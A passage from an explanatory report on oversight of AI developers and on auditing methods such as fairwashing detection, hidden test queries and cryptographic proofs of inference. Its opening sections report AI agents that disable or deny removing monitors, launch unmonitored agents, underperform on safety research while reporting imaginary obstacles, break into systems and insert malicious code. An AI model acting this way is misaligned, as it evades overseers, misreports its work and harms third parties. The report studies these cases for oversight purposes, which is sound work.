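OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and its systems did not automatically stop either agent. It said it had seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new agents that were not monitored. Counting only the first agent would overstate monitoring coverage. OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written safety argument for each type of work its agents do, and to shut down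 any work that does not meet this requirement. It had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour.

Staff sometimes notice problems that the monitors miss. OpenAI's researchers saw that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, was abandoning working solutions and reporting imaginary obstacles when it worked on safety research. The monitors had not flagged this as misalignment, and most of the transcripts contained no obvious decision to do poor work. The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks, described either as improving AI capabilities or as safety research. It met about 16 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and about 10 per cent under the second. One of the researchers suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse openly, according to Zvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.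 No single transcript could have proved the pattern, because poor work on one task looks like an ordinary failure.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of discovering them. But it chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more details about the Hugging Face attack came out in August, including that the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand. It also reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

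### How long it took to tell the people affected

The people whose systems an agent enters often find out late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. In July, a Claude model meant to demonstrate how to use web pages filled in a police form with an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic disclosed the case in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, Fortune reported. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), and Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its controls worked.

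Such a delay includes both the time the developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Anthropic's model Claude broke into a company's system in January 2026, and Anthropic did not notice until August. A rule requiring developers to report incidents sooner after noticing them would have made little difference to that company. The company might have found the intrusion in its own logs, but it would not necessarily have known that an AI model was responsible.

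External oversight is easier when an outsider holds the records from the start. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute and Anthropic each investigated and published their results on 23 October. The institute found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of the runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Anthropic could not have kept this incident to itself, but the public waited three months for the details.

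### Whether METR can be a real check

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research, engineering and evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also needs companies to keep inviting it back. A reader commenting on METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR admitted in the report that its dependence on good relationships had influenced the design of the project and how hard it resisted redactions.

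Others object to personal connections between developers and their reviewers. TheBlaze's opinion piece *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR began as part of an organisation led by a former colleague and housemate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The article is openly partisan, and its talk of globalist cronies adds nothing to the argument. It is still fair for readers to know about the connection, as it would be if an accountant had similar ties to a company they audited.

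METR's record is the best answer to both criticisms. It rejected the staff survey, called the August report far from adequate, and suggested that Anthropic had passed a warning threshold without acknowledging it. A reviewer who wanted only to please the company is unlikely to have published any of this. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk in every one of these reviews. It may well have been right each time, but the absence of a catastrophe can't confirm that, because even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, a year without one would still have been by far the most likely outcome. The arrangement will face a harder test when METR believes that the risk is high and the company disagrees, because the company will then have much more reason to use a veto or end the arrangement.

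Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as part of its call for the industry to slow down. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this promise but was a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful. METR expects its future reviews to have better terms than the October one. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins.

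Evaluators embedded with a developer resemble bank examiners, who work inside large banks and see records the public does not. Examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so secrecy alone does not make this kind of oversight worthless. But an examiner works for a public authority that can demand documents and order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't choose a different examiner or cancel the examination. An evaluator invited by a developer has none of these powers unless the developer grants them. Embedded evaluators could find a filter that isn't running or a set of transcripts that nobody searched, which a reviewer with only a finished report could not. They would still need the developer's cooperation to get the problem fixed or to tell the public about it.

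### Legal duties to report on internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some reporting from the largest AI developers whether or not they invite outside reviewers. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

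SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor and denied it seems to meet most of this definition. But the developer first judges whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and OpenAI did not give the case its top severity rating. A break-in that injures nobody may not qualify either. And since the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, the deadline does not apply to an incident recorded only in transcripts that nobody has read.

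Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate and weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

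The code requires a model report only for models put on the EU market. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. The code would not require a model report on Model 2 unless Anthropic decided to release it, however much the company used it internally. The California law would cover any assessment Anthropic made of catastrophic risk from that internal use.

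## How an auditor can verify what the operator supplies

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read internal documents, but it depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence. Many auditors have less access. They send an operator a list of cases, receive the system's answers, and have to decide whether those answers came from the same system that people use.

An operator may give an auditor different answers from those it gives its users. Let *h* be the system in use, which takes a case *x*, such as a loan application, and gives an answer *h*(*x*), such as approve or refuse. The auditor sends *n* cases and receives an answer *g*(*x*) for each. The auditor wants to know whether *g* meets some standard, such as the four-fifths rule, and whether *g* is the same as *h*.

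An impact ratio can show whether *g* meets the standard, but not whether *g* equals *h*. Supplied logs and totals have the same problem, which is why Guidehouse's exact match with Meta's figures did not show that the underlying totals were right. Sending more cases does not help, because without other information, a fair system and a set of answers that only looks fair produce the same evidence. The auditor needs some information that the operator did not supply or cannot change.

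### Comparison with a second source

A second source is a record of the system's behaviour that the operator does not control, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows how an auditor can use a second source even if it does not perfectly match the operator's answers. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

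The auditor collects answers through the operator's audit interface, then observations from another source, such as the web pages that ordinary users see. The auditor compares the two sets and counts the mismatches. Some will occur even if the operator is honest. For example, the audit interface may record an applicant's sex while the public page shows only a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name and may guess wrong.

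In the experiment, the guesses were right 94.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, an honest operator would produce about 7 mismatches on average in 127 matched cases. An auditor who objects only when there are 13 or more mismatches would wrongly accuse an honest operator less than 5 per cent of the time.

The experiment used a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000. The model gave women the favourable answer at 0.24 times the rate for men. The researchers simulated an audit interface that changed 32 per cent of the unfavourable answers for women, enough to make the model appear to pass the four-fifths rule. They report a 70 per cent chance of detecting the changes with 127 cross-checks, and practically 100 per cent with about 340. The total budget was 750 queries, so each cross-check left fewer queries for measuring the disparity.

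The 70 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. If 32 per cent of all the matched answers had changed, the formula would predict about 43 mismatches, which the auditor would almost certainly notice. The figure may be lower because the simulation changed answers only for women, who are a minority in these data.

The auditor must also find out from an independent source, such as a census, how often guessing people's sex from their names gives the wrong answer. If the operator could persuade the auditor that the error rate was 35 per cent, the auditor would expect 44 mismatches and ignore 43.

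The method assumes that the operator cannot recognise the auditor's visits to the second source and treat them differently. It also requires a second source to exist. Anyone can look at a social media feed, but outsiders can't browse a hospital's sepsis alerts or a benefit office's referrals.

### Knowing what plausible answers look like

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly how a competent system should answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has a private set of cases with correct answers. The auditor sends these cases to the operator, checks whether the answers treat groups equally, and counts the errors. If there are more than a competent model should make, the auditor suspects that the answers did not come from the real system.

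Counting errors can help an auditor detect altered answers, because an operator that changes answers to even out the results for two groups usually makes some of them wrong. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 cases and tolerates 150 errors, and the real system makes 120. The operator could then turn 30 correct answers into wrong ones without arousing suspicion. On an easier task, where the auditor tolerates 50 errors and the real system makes 45, it could do this to only 5.

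The auditor has to keep the collection private. The researchers proved that an operator that knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible can always find a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. An auditor who relies on a well-known public dataset therefore gets little protection.

The chance of detection also depends on how unequal the correct answers are. If the correct answers already give both groups the same approval rate, a set of altered answers that does the same will look plausible, and the researchers' formula puts the chance of detection at zero. The chance rises with the number of correct answers the operator must change to equalize the approval rates. The formula assumes that every plausible model is equally likely, which makes the mathematics manageable but is unlikely to be true.

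The researchers tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on census data from Minnesota, with up to 5,000 cases per audit. In many of the tests, an operator could conceal a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the difference the operator could conceal fell towards zero as the auditor used more cases. For another photo task and for predicting who had a job, the operator could still conceal some of the difference however many cases the auditor used.

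The smiling task was easier because good models make few mistakes on it, so the auditor can set a strict limit. Predicting benefit fraud or sepsis is probably more like predicting employment, and the correct answers are in doubt. The method also assumes that an honest operator always stays within the limit, but an operator with a poor model could exceed it and look dishonest when it is only incompetent.

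### Hidden test queries

An auditor can also include cases for which the system's real answer is already known, perhaps because a colleague obtained it earlier as an ordinary customer. If the operator now gives a different answer, the auditor has caught an alteration. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of this happening at least once:

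chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

Here *n* is the number of cases in the audit, *m* is the number of altered answers, *k* is the number of test queries, and *q* is the chance that the operator cannot distinguish a test query from the other cases. Each test query catches an alteration with probability *qm*/*n*, so the chance that all *k* miss is (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

Suppose the operator cannot recognise any test queries, so *q* is 1, and it alters 5 per cent of its answers. With 60 test queries, the chance that none receives an altered answer is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 95 per cent. The table gives other combinations, also with *q* equal to 1.

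| Share of answers altered | 20 test queries | 60 test queries | 300 test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If the operator alters 5 per cent of answers, an auditor with 60 test queries has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, which falls to 78 per cent if the operator recognises half of the queries. Small alterations are a more serious problem. Godinot and colleagues calculate that changing two answers in an audit of 400 cases can hide a difference of one percentage point between two equal groups. Two answers are 0.5 per cent of the total, so an auditor with 60 test queries would detect the change only about a quarter of the time.

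The formula also assumes that any unexpected answer is an alteration. This is reasonable if the auditor obtained the known answers from the operator's own public service and the system has not changed since. It is less reasonable if the known answers are human judgments, because a model's unaltered answers will sometimes differ from those.

To make alterations harder to target, the researchers propose hiding which cases the auditor will use:

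1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The operator answers every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that allows the auditor to detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor draws a random sample from the pool and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. The operator does not learn which answers the auditor fetched, and the auditor learns nothing about the rest.

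Retrieval from a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds. The researchers calculated the benefit for several datasets, including records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The operator was trying to hide half of a 16-point difference between racial groups, and the auditor had 50 test queries with *q* set at 0.8. The chance of detection was 68 per cent when the operator knew which cases the auditor would use and 90 per cent when it did not.

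The improvement depends on how cautious the operator is. The 90 per cent detection rate assumes that the operator removes the whole racial difference from the pool, in case the auditor draws an unfavourable sample. An operator that accepted an even chance of failing the audit could alter about half as many answers. This is the same share of the pool as in an open audit, so detection would stay at 68 per cent.

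The method did worst on a collection of social media posts, where the researchers compared languages and the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the pool. The chance of detection was below 3 per cent even with 50 test queries and a hidden sample. The difference between the groups was only 0.8 percentage points to begin with, so the operator needed to change very few answers. The researchers recommend large pools and samples with enough cases from each group. They also warn that passing the audit is weak evidence of how the system treats cases unlike those in the pool.

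### Why flexible models are hard to audit

An operator can replace its model after an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the new model must repeat every answer the auditor has already seen. The auditor knows what type of model the operator uses and can choose each query based on earlier answers. The paper proves that if this type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries can do better than picking them at random.

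An auditor can infer more from a few queries when the model is inflexible. Suppose a lender approves only applicants above some income. If it refuses an applicant with £18,000 and approves one with £20,000, the auditor knows the decision for everyone outside that range after two queries. A very flexible model could approve the applicant with £20,000 and refuse one with £30,000. After querying 500 applicants from a pool of 10,000, the auditor would know the decisions for those 500 but could not be sure of the decisions for the other 9,500.

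In tests of common models for tabular data, the more flexible ones were harder to audit robustly. This matters because many deployed models are flexible enough to fit large datasets almost perfectly.

Despite the theorem, an auditor can still estimate an approval rate to within about 3 percentage points from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, provided the answers are genuine and the model stays the same. But the auditor cannot improve on this with cleverer questions, and the result may not hold if the operator changes its model the next day. The researchers conclude that regulators need more than the ability to submit queries. A regulator could, for example, require the operator to commit to a particular model in a way that outsiders can check.

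### Cryptographic proofs

An operator can prove which model produced an answer by first publishing a commitment, a code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The operator cannot change the weights without changing the commitment. When the model answers a request, the operator can produce a proof that the committed model gave that answer to that request. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model.

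Until recently, proving a model's output was far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On one H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, it handles about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

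Another system came out the same month. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes proofs for smaller models with about 30 billion parameters.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
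| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random choices between possible next words | No | Yes |

The costs are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured against widely used software for running models and Solberg measured against Sable's own software. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal secret weights.

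Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it, but an auditor might not need a proof of every answer. If the auditor picked one request in 1,000 at random and demanded a proof, this would add only about 7 to 9 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

A more basic difficulty is that both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, in which tiny rounding differences can change the word produced. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the words the whole-number version ranked highest, none matched at every position. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check. It could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but that version may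 be slightly worse. In Solberg's test of one model, the whole-number version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that cover the floating-point model a company really runs, but check only a random selection of the computation to save effort. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation for every response and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Song has demonstrated complete proofs only on small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses random spot checks, which reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds but give a weaker guarantee.

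The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol with a computer proof assistant but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the fast program people would use all match.

### What a valid proof leaves open

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, such proofs could still show an auditor whether the model now running is the one that third parties evaluated. METR and other reviewers usually have to take the developer's word for this.

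A proof covers only the requests that the operator presents. Suppose a company handles a million requests but logs only 900,000 and supplies a valid proof for each. An auditor could check all 900,000 without learning that 100,000 were missing. To discover this, the auditor would need an independent count, such as the number of patients a hospital admitted or the number of customers a bank billed.

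A proof also cannot show that the labels or inputs are correct. It could establish that a sepsis model gave a patient a score of 37, but not that the patient had sepsis. A lender could prove that its model refused an application that listed an income of £15,000, even if the applicant earned £50,000 and somebody had mistyped the figure.

### Registering the analysis in advance

An operator can also mislead an auditor with correct figures by calculating many and reporting only the best, as the hypothetical lender could with its two age ratios. If an operator runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

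An operator can also train many models and keep the one that gives the result it wants, because models with almost identical accuracy often disagree about individual people. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, found that choosing a model this way could reverse decisions about a large share of individuals in four common datasets on credit, income and reoffending. It could also reverse a model's estimate of how climate change affects extreme wildfires in California.

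Chou and colleagues considered which audits would detect this kind of selection. An auditor who had the documentation and could query the model would find nothing wrong. An auditor who also had the training data and code could retrain the model, but would get exactly the one the operator disclosed, because the operator did train it that way. Cryptographic proofs of training have the same weakness, since they don't reveal the models the operator trained and discarded.

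The recommended remedy is pre-registration, which is already common in clinical trials. Before doing the analysis, the operator gives a dated plan to somebody else, such as a regulator. A lender's plan might specify which months of applications it will use, which age groups it will compare, whether it will count all flags or only mistaken ones, and how it will treat missing answers. It would also list the models the lender will try and the rule for choosing between them. The auditor can then compare the report with the plan and ask the lender to explain any differences.

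Pre-registration is harder to apply to monitoring than to a clinical trial, because an operator sees its own figures every week. A lender that has seen last year's ratios could register whichever one looks best. The plan should therefore cover data that do not exist yet, such as next year's applications. Pre-registration also can't fix a badly chosen measure. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the variance formula in advance, and it still allowed large disparities for small groups.

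A public register would also list analyses that an operator planned but never reported, so outsiders would at least know whom to ask for them. Some New York employers, for example, paid for bias audits and then kept them private.
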